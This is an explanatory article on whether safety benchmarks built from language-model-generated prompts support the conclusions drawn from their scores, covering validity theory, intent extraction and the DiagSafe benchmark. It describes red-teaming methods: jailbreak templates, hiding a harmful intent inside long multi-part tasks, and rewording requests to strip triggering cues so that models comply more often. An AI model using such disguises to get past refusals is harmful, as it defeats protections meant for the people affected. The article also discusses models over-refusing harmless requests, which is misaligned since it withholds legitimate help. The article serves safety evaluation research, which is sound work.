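# Validity of language-model-generated prompts for safety evaluation

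## Synthetic safety prompts and the claims their scores are used for

Synthetic safety prompts are test requests written by a language model to find out whether a language model, often a different one, will help with something harmful. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and a safety benchmark, which is a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, measures how often that training fails. People wrote many of the existing prompt sets by hand, but language models increasingly write new ones. The model starts from existing harmful prompts, identifies what the asker wanted, rewords it and places it in new contexts. Validity, a term from psychological and educational testing, refers to whether the resulting scores support the conclusions people draw from them.

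### The parts of a safety test

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a chatbot for ten enthusiastic reviews under the names of invented customers, and a developer wants to test how models handle such requests. The owner's message is the *source prompt*, an existing prompt used to make new ones. Source prompts can come from user logs, other benchmarks or examples in policy documents. The *intent* is what the owner wants to obtain, described independently of the request's wording and setting. Here, it is praise that readers will mistake for reviews by real diners. The *generator* is the language model that turns this intent into test prompts. It can reword the request but keep the setting, which is *reformulation*, or carry the intent into another setting, task, role or language, which is *transposition*. For example, a transposed prompt might ask for a long plan for the restaurant's opening month,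 with the fake reviews as one item.

The developer sends the finished prompts to the *target model*, the one under test. A *judge*, which may be a language model, a smaller classifier or a person, marks each answer safe or unsafe. The *unsafe rate* is the share of test prompts whose answers the judge marks unsafe. If the developer sends 200 prompts and the judge marks 30 of the answers unsafe because they contain usable fake reviews, the unsafe rate is 15%.

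A model can reach an unsafe rate of zero by refusing everything, so developers also check for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. They can detect it only with harmless prompts. For example, a model over-refuses if it won't help a business owner answer a hostile but genuine review, since the owner has asked for nothing dishonest.

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Beijing Normal University, has all of these parts. It used one model (DeepSeek-V3.2) as the generator and another (Hy3) as the judge, and tested 11 target models. Its first prompt set, DiagBase, has 2,401 prompts and mixes plain harmful requests with requests inside stock jailbreak templates, which are built to get past a model's refusals. Its second, DiagAttack, has 1,088 prompts, made by rewriting plain requests from DiagBase so that the harmful intent sat inside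 a complicated task with many instructions. Unsafe rates ran from 2% to 33% on DiagBase, while 8 of the 11 models exceeded 40% on DiagAttack. The models were the same and the intents came from the same pool, so an unsafe rate describes a model's responses to a particular set of prompts and is incomplete without a description of those prompts. The rates also depend on the set-up, and these describe the bare models, run without the standing instructions and outside filters that a commercial service may add.

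### Why developers generate prompts

Developers could take test prompts from logs of real conversations, but these logs contain private information and few harmful requests. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) list privacy among the constraints on collecting them. They also cite figures from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with a chatbot, where self-harm accounts for about 0.05% of queries, hate or toxicity for 0.14%, violence or extremism for 0.79% and sexual content for 5.93%. At that rate for self-harm, a developer would have to search about two million queries to find a thousand about it, and some of those may well come from people in distress who are asking for nothing harmful.

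People can write the missing prompts themselves, but the work is slow and the resulting datasets tend to be small. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving language-model safety. Datasets of up to 1,000 entries were mostly narrow tests that researchers wrote for their own papers, and the smallest held 40 prompts. Datasets of 100,000 entries or more tended to come from templates or language models. Coverage was also uneven, with 113 of the datasets in English only. A generator can fill such gaps on demand. Li and colleagues specified 84 categories of harm and had the generator write prompts for them in Chinese and English, both as single messages and as longer conversations, producing about as many Chinese prompts as English ones.

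Röttger and colleagues began their collection of 144 datasets with a list of 44, which they published in January 2024. Advertising the list on social media brought in 51 more, and following the references in the datasets' papers added another 49. They included only publicly available text datasets released between June 2018 and 17 December 2024, and recorded 23 pieces of information about each. Of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023, 21 (20.6%) consisted entirely of prompts or multiple-choice questions generated by language models, most commonly a variant of GPT-3.5.

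The review describes this as a trend towards fully synthetic datasets. The 20.6% figure combines two years, so it does not by itself establish a rise, and it excludes datasets in which a language model only extended or varied human material. The review also found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. Researchers often then altered the borrowed entries with templates or a language model. Any flaw in an older dataset can carry over into the newer one this way.

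### Validity as a property of an interpretation

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity is a property of what test scores mean and of the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. The US professional standards for educational and psychological testing, as Shepard (2016) quotes them, likewise define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. The same benchmark can therefore support one interpretation of its score well and another hardly at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, applies this view to language models and treats a benchmark score as support for an inference about a stated capability or safety property.

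There is a rival account on which validity does belong to the instrument, for instance because the property under test causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the two accounts as complementary and work with the one about interpretations. They write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference that someone wants to draw. Scores and assumptions together have to imply the inference. In the fake-review test, M(F) is the 15%. If I is "this model gives fake reviews to about 15% of owners who ask for them indirectly", then A has to include that the generated prompts still ask for fake reviews, that they resemble the indirect requests owners make, and that the judge recognises a fake review when it reads one. Freiesleben and Zezulka take a procedure of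 four steps from educational testing: define the inference, specify the conditions under which it holds, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence bears out. The procedure is iterative, so the narrowed inference goes through the steps again.

The most modest inference runs from the prompts in the test to further prompts of the same sort. Let u(x) be 1 if the judge marks the target model's answer to prompt x unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The observed unsafe rate on n prompts is

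û = (1/n) Σ u(xᵢ)

and it estimates U = E[u(X)], the rate one would find over the whole distribution from which the prompts came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that suffice for this step, and allow that weaker ones can do. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The items must be independent draws from one distribution. There must be enough of them.

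Generated prompts are a sample from the distribution of prompts this generator writes when given these source prompts and instructions. Increasing the sample from 200 prompts to 20,000 brings û very close to U for that distribution. The larger sample doesn't show that U is also the rate for restaurant owners, or for people who set out to break the model, so those claims need separate evidence.

A *construct* is the property that a test aims to measure, such as resistance to disguised harmful requests. Messick names two ways a test can fail to measure it. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test is too narrow. For example, a test of "deceptive marketing" that contains only requests for restaurant reviews omits most of its subject. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than the construct affects the scores. For example, a model may refuse a prompt only because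 it contains an openly alarming word, which makes the model look better at recognising the intent than it is. A prompt may also hide the intent in a task so long that a weak model cannot complete it, and the judge then records the failure as a safe answer. A test can have both problems at once.

### Kinds of validity

Messick treated the evidence for an interpretation as one body with several aspects. Other work, including *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates the types of validity. In practice, the names are useful mainly because each identifies a different check.

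*Content validity* concerns whether the items cover all the important parts of the construct. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of 210 safety benchmarks (68%) use isolated, single-turn exchanges. These benchmarks lack content validity for claims about long conversations, in which a user may gradually work towards a harmful answer.

*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If two benchmarks are both meant to measure resistance to disguised requests, the same models should score near the top on both. *Discriminant validity* is a lack of correlation with measures of something else. A scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives the example of a test for strategic deception, which has to distinguish deception from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. For prompts that hide an intent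 inside a demanding task, the main alternative to rule out is that the scores reflect skill at following instructions. Checking either kind of validity requires data on many models and several tests, which a later section discusses.

A score has *predictive validity* if it forecasts a later outcome that matters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies this to AI, where the outcome is performance in real deployment. A developer could test it by measuring the unsafe rates of ten models before release, counting harmful answers per million conversations afterwards, and checking whether both measures rank the models in the same order.

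*Ecological validity* is how closely the test situation resembles the setting the claim is about. Yu and colleagues cite a social-bias benchmark question in which a speaker says that a doctor had a slim patient and an obese one, and the model has to say who has had healthy habits recently. Real medical questions come with clinical facts and a history. Röttger and colleagues raise the same concern about generated prompts in general, doubting that they reproduce the mess and variety of real use. They add that jailbreak tests represent sophisticated attackers but not vulnerable people who mean no harm.

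### Five claims for one score

People could cite an unsafe rate of 15% on the fake-review test to support at least five claims. The claims differ in which prompts a tester would have to sample and in whether the average or the worst case is the right summary.

| Claim | Population of prompts to sample | Average or worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses open requests | Plainly worded harmful requests, across the harms and languages that the claim names | Average within each harm |
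| The model resists disguised requests | The wordings and settings that a determined user would try | Worst case |
| Harm is rare in deployment | Real use, with each type of request as frequent as it is there | Average weighted by frequency |
| Harmless requests get an answer | Harmless requests, both everyday ones and ones that resemble harmful ones | Average for each group |
| A safety classifier catches what it should | The messages that reach the classifier, harmful and harmless | Average for ordinary traffic, worst case for deliberate evasion |

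The claim about open requests is the easiest to test, because a plainly worded request for fake reviews is hard to misread. Refusal rates have to be averaged separately for each harm, because a model that refuses nearly everything in nine categories and nothing in the tenth may still have a high overall rate. Prompts that a generator has softened or moved to another setting are unsuitable for testing this claim, since a model can fail on them and still refuse every open request.

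Resistance to disguise should be measured by the worst case because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 64% for 20 attempts at p = 5%. Real attempts are hardly independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse similar ones, so this figure illustrates the gap between one attempt and many and is not a forecast. An average over disguises also depends on which ones the generator happened to write. Adding a hundred clumsy disguises would lower the unsafe rate without any change in the model. One working disguise proves a weakness, but no sample can prove that none exists, and a search that finds none is reassuring only to the extent that it was thorough.

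Claims about deployment need the frequencies that a benchmark usually discards. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of such requests in real use

Yu and colleagues apply the correction to refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark that draws its risk categories from regulatory documents, using each category's share of WildChat. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the models, refused 80.6% of the benchmark's prompts about sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence or extremism. After the correction, unrefused prompts about sexual content make up about 1.15% of all queries, and those about violence or extremism about 0.12%. This tenfold difference comes almost entirely from how often users ask about each category. The calculation counts every response other than a refusal as an exposure to harm. It also assumes that the model would refuse real requests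 in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's. If the benchmark prompts were elaborately disguised requests that real users seldom write, multiplying by the category's real share would not correct the estimate. Yu and colleagues also warn of sampling bias in WildChat and offer the numbers as an illustration.

An unsafe rate does not measure how a model handles harmless requests. Measuring over-refusal requires harmless prompts, and the result depends on which ones the tester chooses. Most of what people ask a chatbot is nowhere near any harm, so a model's average refusal rate over everyday use may be close to zero even if it refuses a good share of the owners who want help with genuine reviews. Both rates are legitimate, but they measure different things, and a developer who reports only one should say which.

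The last claim is about a *safety classifier*, a separate model that labels messages or answers as harmful so that a service can block them. Measuring its quality takes at least two numbers, the share of harmful messages it catches and the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. How many of its alarms are correct also depends on how common harmful messages are. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, 99% of its alarms are correct on a test set that is half harmful. In a million real messages of which one in a thousand is harmful, the same classifier raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is correct. Generated prompts can help estimate the 95% figure if they resemble the harmful messages the service receives, but to help estimate the 1% figure they would have to resemble the full range of harmless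 messages.

Developers also use scores to compare models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which discusses attack success rates, argues that applying the same procedure to both sides of a comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Even when every model faces the same prompts, a long, intricate prompt set can make a weak model look safer than a strong one, because the weak model fails at the task before it reaches the harmful part.

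### What benchmark developers report

Two large reviews show how often developers supply the evidence that such claims require. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined benchmarks for language models in general. The review began with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened the abstracts and left 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. One main reviewer per article filled in a questionnaire about the property the benchmark claimed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

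Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give harmlessness as an example of a property with conflicting definitions. Language models wrote at least some of the test items in 31.2% of the benchmarks. This figure is not comparable with the 20.6% reported by Röttger and colleagues, who looked only at safety datasets and counted only those that were entirely synthetic. Of the articles, 53.4% presented evidence for the validity of their benchmark, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If the 53.4% rate applied to the fake-review score, the chance that the developer had given any reason to accept the paper's interpretation of the 15% would be about even.

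These percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and only 8.1% of its articles concern alignment, the category closest to safety. Still, if coding errors had shifted the 16.0% figure by several points, the practice it measures would still be uncommon.

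Yu and colleagues studied only safety benchmarks. They searched machine learning, language processing and fairness conferences, as well as preprints, for benchmark papers with safety-related keywords, and checked the abstracts by hand. They then coded benchmarks in batches until new patterns stopped appearing, at about 160, and continued to 210 to confirm this. One of them coded each benchmark and another checked the coding. Sampling until saturation is good for finding which practices exist but weaker for estimating how common they are, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as indicative. They also define safety broadly, including bias, privacy and fairness.

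By their count, 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test only predefined risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 look for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate, and just 2 found risks that nobody had foreseen. A generator that works through a list of harm categories tests only the risks on that list, but one of those 2 studies used tests written by a language model to discover unexpected behaviour. When the source prompts come from older benchmarks, the generated prompts cover the same predefined risks, even if the settings are new.

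The other main finding is that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) report a pass or fail rate, like the 15% for fake reviews, as their main or only result. Yu and colleagues object that developers present this rate as the probability of unsafe behaviour, when it is the observed frequency on one set of prompts, and they recommend calling it that. A pass or fail rate also gives every failure equal weight, so an answer that invents ten restaurant reviews counts as much as one that helps someone hurt another person. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those justify the degrees with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

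## Choosing source prompts and extracting the intent

User logs, published benchmarks and policy texts can all supply source prompts, but each covers some kinds of request well and leaves out others.

### Logs, benchmarks and policy texts

Logs preserve the way people really phrase things, including harmless requests that sound alarming. Such requests matter because safety classifiers can mistake them for harmful ones. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained a classifier to label prompts harmful or safe and sorted its errors on public test sets. On WildGuardTest, where many prompts are disguised, 69% of the 205 errors were harmful prompts labelled safe. On ToxicChat, which comes from ordinary conversations with a chatbot, 52% of the 252 errors were harmless prompts labelled harmful. A developer who drew only on adversarial collections would see much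 less of this second kind of error. Logs contain few examples of rare harms, as the WildChat figures showed. They also don't record what users did with the answers, so intent still has to be inferred.

Published benchmarks provide harmful prompts that someone has already collected and sorted, but the prompts' origins vary. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024), which used several of these benchmarks in its experiments, describes AdvBench as about 500 harmful instructions on topics from profanity to cybercrime, and DangerousQA as about 200 questions that an OpenAI model wrote from prompts built around six adjectives such as "racist" and "toxic". A developer who rewords DangerousQA is therefore rewording another model's output. Pooling benchmarks broadens the coverage. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) collected more than 22,000 harmful prompts from existing datasets and used clustering, which groups texts by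 similarity, to select a representative subset. The subset still lacks any kind of request that all the contributing datasets missed.

Policy texts offer breadth because they list harms whether or not anyone has asked for them yet. Li and colleagues used this approach for their 84 policy-based categories. But a policy doesn't specify who is asking, how they word the request or what their circumstances are, so the generator has to invent all of these. A policy also covers what a company forbids, which does not exactly match what causes harm. For example, the 11 prohibited categories of HEx-PHI, another set that *Safety Arithmetic* used, include tailored financial advice and political campaigning alongside malware and physical harm.

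Developers often combine these sources. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 harmful intents using categories from earlier benchmarks, policy templates and lists of behaviour from red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for safety training, and sorted them by seven domains of harm and six types of task, such as explanation or troubleshooting. Some combinations of domain and task had few prompts, so the researchers had the generator invent requests for them. This makes the coverage more even, but the invented requests can't be checked against a source prompt.

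### Writing the intent as a record

Extraction turns each source prompt into a short description of what the asker wants. Suppose a restaurant owner writes, "I need more bookings. Write ten glowing reviews of my restaurant, each signed by a different made-up customer, so I can post them on a review site." A person or a model separates the parts of the request and notes the words that support each one.

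| Field | Entry | Support in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted output | Ten favourable reviews | "Write ten glowing reviews" |
| Object | The asker's own restaurant | "my restaurant" |
| Person affected | Diners who rely on reviews | None directly; it follows from the posting |
| Stated purpose | More bookings | "I need more bookings" |
| Details that make it harmful | Invented customers, and publication as genuine | "made-up customer", "post them on a review site" |

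The last row takes the most judgement, and deleting one detail at a time helps. Without "made-up", the owner might want help writing up what real diners told her. Without the review site, the texts might be placeholders in a web designer's page layout. Deleting the remark about bookings doesn't change the harm, so the generator may drop or replace it, and it may also change the number ten. The owner's intent is to get favourable reviews by invented customers and publish them as genuine.

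Ferrao and colleagues gave similar rules to the six students who annotated their dataset, AIMS. The students had to describe the goal in one sentence and leave out the trick that disguised it. They had to rely on the prompt alone and assume no motive that the text did not support. They also could not reduce the intent to a category. The label "fraud" would be correct for the owner's message but useless to a generator. The descriptions had a median length of 11 words, and the median annotation took 57 seconds.

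The extracted intent should include the harm as well as the action. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that process sound and images, counts a request as understood only if the model identifies both the intended action and the resulting harm. Models did worst when the person at risk was the user, and most often judged such requests entirely harmless. This is a good reason to record the affected person in a separate field, even when it seems obvious who that is.

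The record also determines what the generator may vary. Wang and colleagues used five fields, ACT, OBJ, GOAL, CTX and FMT, which correspond roughly to action, object, goal, context and format. They kept the action, object and goal the same in every version of a prompt and changed only the context and format. This division would need care with fake reviews, because posting on a review site looks like context but is half of what makes the request harmful.

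A second reader should then write a record from the same prompt without seeing the first record. Uppaal and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, independently extract a topic summary, harm domain and task type from each prompt, and kept only the prompts on which the models agreed. This filter removes many errors, but not those that both models share. It also tends to discard the prompts whose intent is hardest to read, which may be the ones most needed in a safety test. Four people later checked the finished prompts and found every harm and task label correct. They were not asked to compare the prompts with their sources, so the result supports the labels but doesn't show how faithful the extraction was.

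### Errors in extraction

An extractor can infer a harmful intent that the prompt does not contain. An owner who writes "a competitor posted fake reviews of my restaurant, help me report them" uses many of the same alarming words as the owner in the example. If the extractor records this as a request to write fake reviews, the generator will produce harmful prompts with no basis in the user's message, and any count of how often users ask for fake reviews will be too high. If the generator instead works from the original message but keeps the wrong label, the test will contain a harmless prompt labeled harmful.

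A classifier can describe a prompt's intent accurately and still mislabel the prompt, so the label needs to be checked separately. One ToxicChat user asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. The classifier that Ferrao and colleagues trained correctly described this as a question about such instructions but labelled it harmful. Another version of the model produced nearly the same description and labelled it safe.

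The opposite danger is losing the context that made a request harmful or harmless. Suppose a user asks for ten sample reviews and, two messages later, for a believable username and posting date for each. Neither message is clearly dishonest by itself. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on conversations with images, therefore scores them on the whole exchange. A model should notice when the user's intent becomes unsafe but not refuse before any harm is clear. An extractor given only one message from a log cannot make that distinction. Context can also make a request harmless, as for the web designer who needs placeholder text.

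Extraction can also lose the intent of a disguised prompt, because the extractor may keep the cover story and drop the content it hides. In one AIMS prompt, the user tells the model to speak as a chemistry professor and describe a supposedly harmless, fictional substance. The human annotator recorded that the substance resembled a known poison, but the classifier described only the fictional substance and labelled the prompt safe. Ferrao and colleagues found the same pattern in other errors, where the description repeated framing words such as "hypothetical" or "educational" from the prompt.

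Some prompts have no single intent to extract. "Write ten sample reviews of a restaurant" could come from a web designer or a dishonest owner, and a record that names either one adds information the prompt lacks. *AIMS* annotators could mark a prompt for removal when it was too ambiguous. Removals made up 222 of 1,946 annotations, and most of them used this option. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) keeps such prompts and labels them separately. Its instructions for grading intent include a level between definitely benign and definitely malicious, for requests that look benign but could serve a malicious use.

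Keeping the ambiguous prompts seems better for a benchmark about disguised requests, since a model's behaviour is least certain on them. However, they are harder to generate. Uppaal and colleagues wanted benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task, but GPT-5.4 often made the ambiguous version too benign or too malicious. They had the second model classify every version, sent the failures back for rewriting, and discarded the sets that still failed.

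### How well models state intent

The AIMS study measured how closely a model's description of intent matches a person's. Ferrao and colleagues trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix, a large set of prompts with harm labels. From the rest, they kept prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65, to focus on hard cases. WildGuardMix labels 70.1% of the selected prompts as adversarial. After removals, AIMS had 1,724 annotations on 1,275 prompts, 225 of which had more than one annotator.

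On the shared prompts, chance-corrected agreement about whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55. Ferrao and colleagues compared the descriptions using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when a language model represents two texts in nearly the same way. The similarity between two people's descriptions of the same prompt averaged 0.62. Descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had an average similarity of 0.50 to the human ones.

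The sensible ceiling for the model's score is 0.62, the agreement between people, so its 0.50 falls short by 0.12. How serious that is depends on which words differ. "Get restaurant reviews" and "get fake restaurant reviews" would probably score as very similar, although the word "fake" makes the request harmful. The 0.50 also comes from a single small model on deliberately hard prompts, and a larger one may well do better on ordinary prompts. Judging the match by reading is also difficult. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, agreed with a domain expert on whether a generated description misrepresented the prompt's intent in 74 of 100 cases, and a second person agreed with the expert in 80.

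Wang and colleagues had a firmer standard of comparison because they wrote the intents before the prompts. They gave each of 25 models two wordings of 120 harmful intents, one abstract and one with concrete context, and asked for the five-field record. The models recovered the action, object and goal from both wordings in 2,335 of the 3,000 pairs (78%), but recovered the complete record from both in only 766 (26%). Language models scored the records, and people checked a sample of 400 with many borderline cases. They agreed with the models on 87.1% of the decisions about whether a record passed, but on only 59.3% of the exact scores from 0 to 4. The 78% figure is therefore fairly reliable, and the 26% figure much less so. Both suggest that models usually recover the main intent but lose details, which is a problem when a detail makes the request harmful.

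*Safety for Whom?* tested nine models on spoken requests, and its results are no more reassuring. Gemini-3-flash-preview identified both the action and the harm in 70.7% of requests, and no open-source model did so in more than about half.

Examples written by people appear to help more than just asking for the intent. Ferrao and colleagues measured this by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Without training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.631 when it gave only a label and 0.670 when it stated the intent first. When it reasoned step by step, stating the intent lowered its score slightly, from 0.687 to 0.669. After training on AIMS, the version that gave only a label scored 0.668 and the version that stated the intent scored 0.750. These scores come from the validation data that was also used to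 choose the training settings, so they are probably somewhat too high for the trained versions. In a later experiment on five other test sets, the average F1 was 0.818 when training rewarded correct labels and 0.836 when it also rewarded faithful intents. A developer who uses a model to extract intents would do well to supply some human records as examples and check a sample of the output by hand.

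### Faults that carry over from the source

Even a perfect extractor passes on wrong labels from the source. The AIMS annotators labelled prompts without seeing the WildGuardMix labels, and their labels differed on 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the rest (7.0%). People also disagree with one another on these hard prompts, so the error rate of WildGuardMix as a whole is presumably lower. The new labels seem better on average, since a classifier trained on them scored 0.811 on other test sets, compared with 0.800 for the old labels. A developer who reuses the old labels for borderline prompts will still start with a lot of label noise.

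Wording and repetition in the source prompts also carry over. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench (520 items) and the standard part of HarmBench (200 items) because many later datasets build on them. For example, 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts come directly from AdvBench, so a developer who pools these two datasets counts those 25 twice.

Golchin and Wetter examined the wording by listing the 40 most frequent words, word pairs and word triples in the combined text, after removing function words and common instructions such as "write". The lists are full of *triggering cues*, openly alarming expressions that can prompt a refusal by themselves. Some, like "steal sensitive information", are alarming in any setting, while others, like "without getting caught", consist of neutral words and signal evasion only as part of a harmful request. Golchin and Wetter argue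 that even unskilled attackers rarely write this way. In a separate experiment, models complied far more often after rewording removed the cues.

The lists are good evidence that the two benchmarks repeat a small set of alarming phrases. They don't show what share of prompts contain one, and HarmBench may be less affected because AdvBench supplies 72% of the items. The audit also has no comparable list from real attacks, so the claim about attackers is plausible but untested. Extraction is difficult because a cue can be part of the intent. An owner who wants reviews "that the site won't recognise as fake" is asking for more than one who just wants reviews, so an extractor that deletes the phrase as mere wording changes the request.

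To measure repetition, Golchin and Wetter used a small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector. They averaged the vectors of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each item, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of items a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. An item counts as unique if its similarity to every other item in the set is below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench items have a near-duplicate, and at 0.99, over 11% have an almost exact copy. At 0.85, only about 11% of the items are unique.

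The choice of similarity threshold matters because no value marks the point at which two requests become the same. The share of unique AdvBench items rises from about 11% at a threshold of 0.85 to nearly 89% at 0.99. A low threshold may merge requests that share a topic but differ in intent, such as writing a fake review and reporting one, while a high threshold misses duplicates that express the same intent in different words. An item counts as unique only if it has no duplicates, so neither copy of a repeated request is counted. When Golchin and Wetter kept one item from each group of duplicates at 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 items to 207, while all 200 HarmBench items remained. The count of 207 is more useful than the share of unique items for judging how many different requests AdvBench contains.

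As a baseline, Golchin and Wetter used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and sampled as many problems as each safety set has items. The sizes need to match because a larger set has more pairs that could be close matches (520 items form 134,940 pairs, while 200 items form only 19,900). At a similarity threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the mathematics problems were unique in the sample that matched AdvBench. In the smaller comparison, with HarmBench, 16% of the HarmBench items were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics problems. Golchin and Wetter regard the baseline as lenient, since nobody expects ordinary mathematics problems to be carefully crafted or unusual, as real attacks are.

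In another respect, the GSM8K baseline is strict, because two AdvBench items can look alike more easily than two mathematics problems, even if their intents differ. An AdvBench item is typically one short instruction with a stock opening, while a school mathematics problem usually tells a small story with its own names, objects and quantities. Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to reduce the effect of shared openings on similarity. A set of harmless one-sentence instructions would have been a fairer comparison. HarmBench is closer to that than GSM8K is, since it also consists of harmful requests, and at a similarity threshold of 0.85 its share of duplicates is 16%, against about 89% for AdvBench. The difference in size is unlikely to explain this gap, because the larger sample of mathematics problems had only a few more duplicates than the smaller one. A collection of harmful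 requests therefore need not be as repetitive as AdvBench.

Generating more prompts does not fix duplication among the source prompts. If a developer rewrites each of the 520 AdvBench items in ten new settings, the benchmark will have 5,200 prompts but roughly 207 different requests, and the requests with the most copies will weigh most in the unsafe rate. Removing near-duplicates from the finished prompts won't help much, because the new settings make copies of the same request look different. It is better to look for duplicates among the intent records, before the generator writes any prompts.

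## Reformulating the intent and moving it to another context

Once each source prompt has an intent record, the generator can write new prompts from that record by reformulation, which changes only the wording, or by transposition, which also changes the setting, task, role or language. Both methods must keep the details that make the request harmful, because otherwise the unsafe rate measures responses to requests that the developer never meant to test.

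### What each change must preserve

The table shows both operations applied to the restaurant owner's message. It also includes a *harmless twin*, a prompt that asks for something harmless but is otherwise as close as possible to a harmful one.

| Version | Prompt | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Source | I need more bookings. Write ten glowing reviews of my restaurant, each signed by a different made-up customer, so I can post them on a review site. | |
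| Reformulation | Could you draft ten enthusiastic write-ups of my restaurant for me to put on a review site? Invent a different diner as the author of each. | The wording |
| Transposition | My restaurant opens in March. Plan the first month for me, with a staff rota, an opening-night menu, a budget for flowers, and ten favourable reviews by invented diners for me to post on a review site. | The setting and the task |
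| Harmless twin | I need more bookings. Write ten glowing reviews of my restaurant, each signed by a different made-up customer, so I can check the page layout before our new website opens. | The use of the texts |

The reformulation drops the remark about bookings, which had no part in the harm, and keeps the invented authors and the review site. It also asks for the same amount of help. "How do some restaurants get so many good reviews?" is on the same topic, but a straightforward answer harms nobody. A version that also asked how to get past the site's fraud checks would be more harmful than the original. A model may reasonably treat these requests differently, so a developer who mixes them cannot attribute a change in the unsafe rate to the wording.

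Transposition is riskier because the new setting adds content of its own, which can turn the harmful part into text the model only has to process. If the new task is to summarise a news report about an owner who invented ten diners, the prompt keeps most of the alarming words, but the model no longer has to write a fake review. The setting can also make the request legitimate, for example if a review site's fraud team wants ten samples to train its staff. It also adds work, and a weak model may fail at that work before it gets to the reviews. A developer can check for this by sending the same plan with ten thank-you notes in place of the reviews. If the model also leaves out the notes, the missing reviews are not evidence of caution.

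A harmless twin instead changes the intent and leaves everything else the same. The twin in the table keeps "glowing reviews" and "made-up customer", so a model that refuses it is probably reacting to the words. But the twin is harmless only if the owner is honest, since she could post the same ten texts the next day. A twin that asked for replies to ten genuine reviews would avoid this problem, but it would share less wording with the original. The twins closest to the original therefore often have the labels that are easiest to dispute.

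### How DiagSafe turns policies into prompts

DiagBase and DiagAttack, the two prompt sets by Li and colleagues, form the DiagSafe benchmark. The researchers started from policy texts instead of user prompts. They collected public safety guidelines from the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere, and extracted 204 provisions. A language model merged and expanded these into draft labels, which safety specialists then corrected, deleting any unrelated to safety. This produced 84 labels in 11 broad categories. Each label has a specification with a definition, the principles behind it, the behaviour that violates it and the behaviour it permits. The permitted behaviour is useful to a generator because it marks where a topic stops being harmful.

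Because the list draws on several jurisdictions, it isn't limited by one company's omissions. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model drafted the specifications, so rare, new or very local harms may be missing.

For each label, the generator writes prompts in batches of ten, half of them single messages and half conversations. Its instructions call for two prompts with no adversarial technique, three with one technique and five that combine two or three. If the finished set kept these proportions, plain requests make up only about a fifth of even the base set. An inspecting model then grades each draft as high quality, acceptable or poor, and rewrites the poor ones. A draft can be poor because it has drifted from its label, because no real user would write it, or because it is too easy. This step produced the 2,401 prompts of DiagBase.

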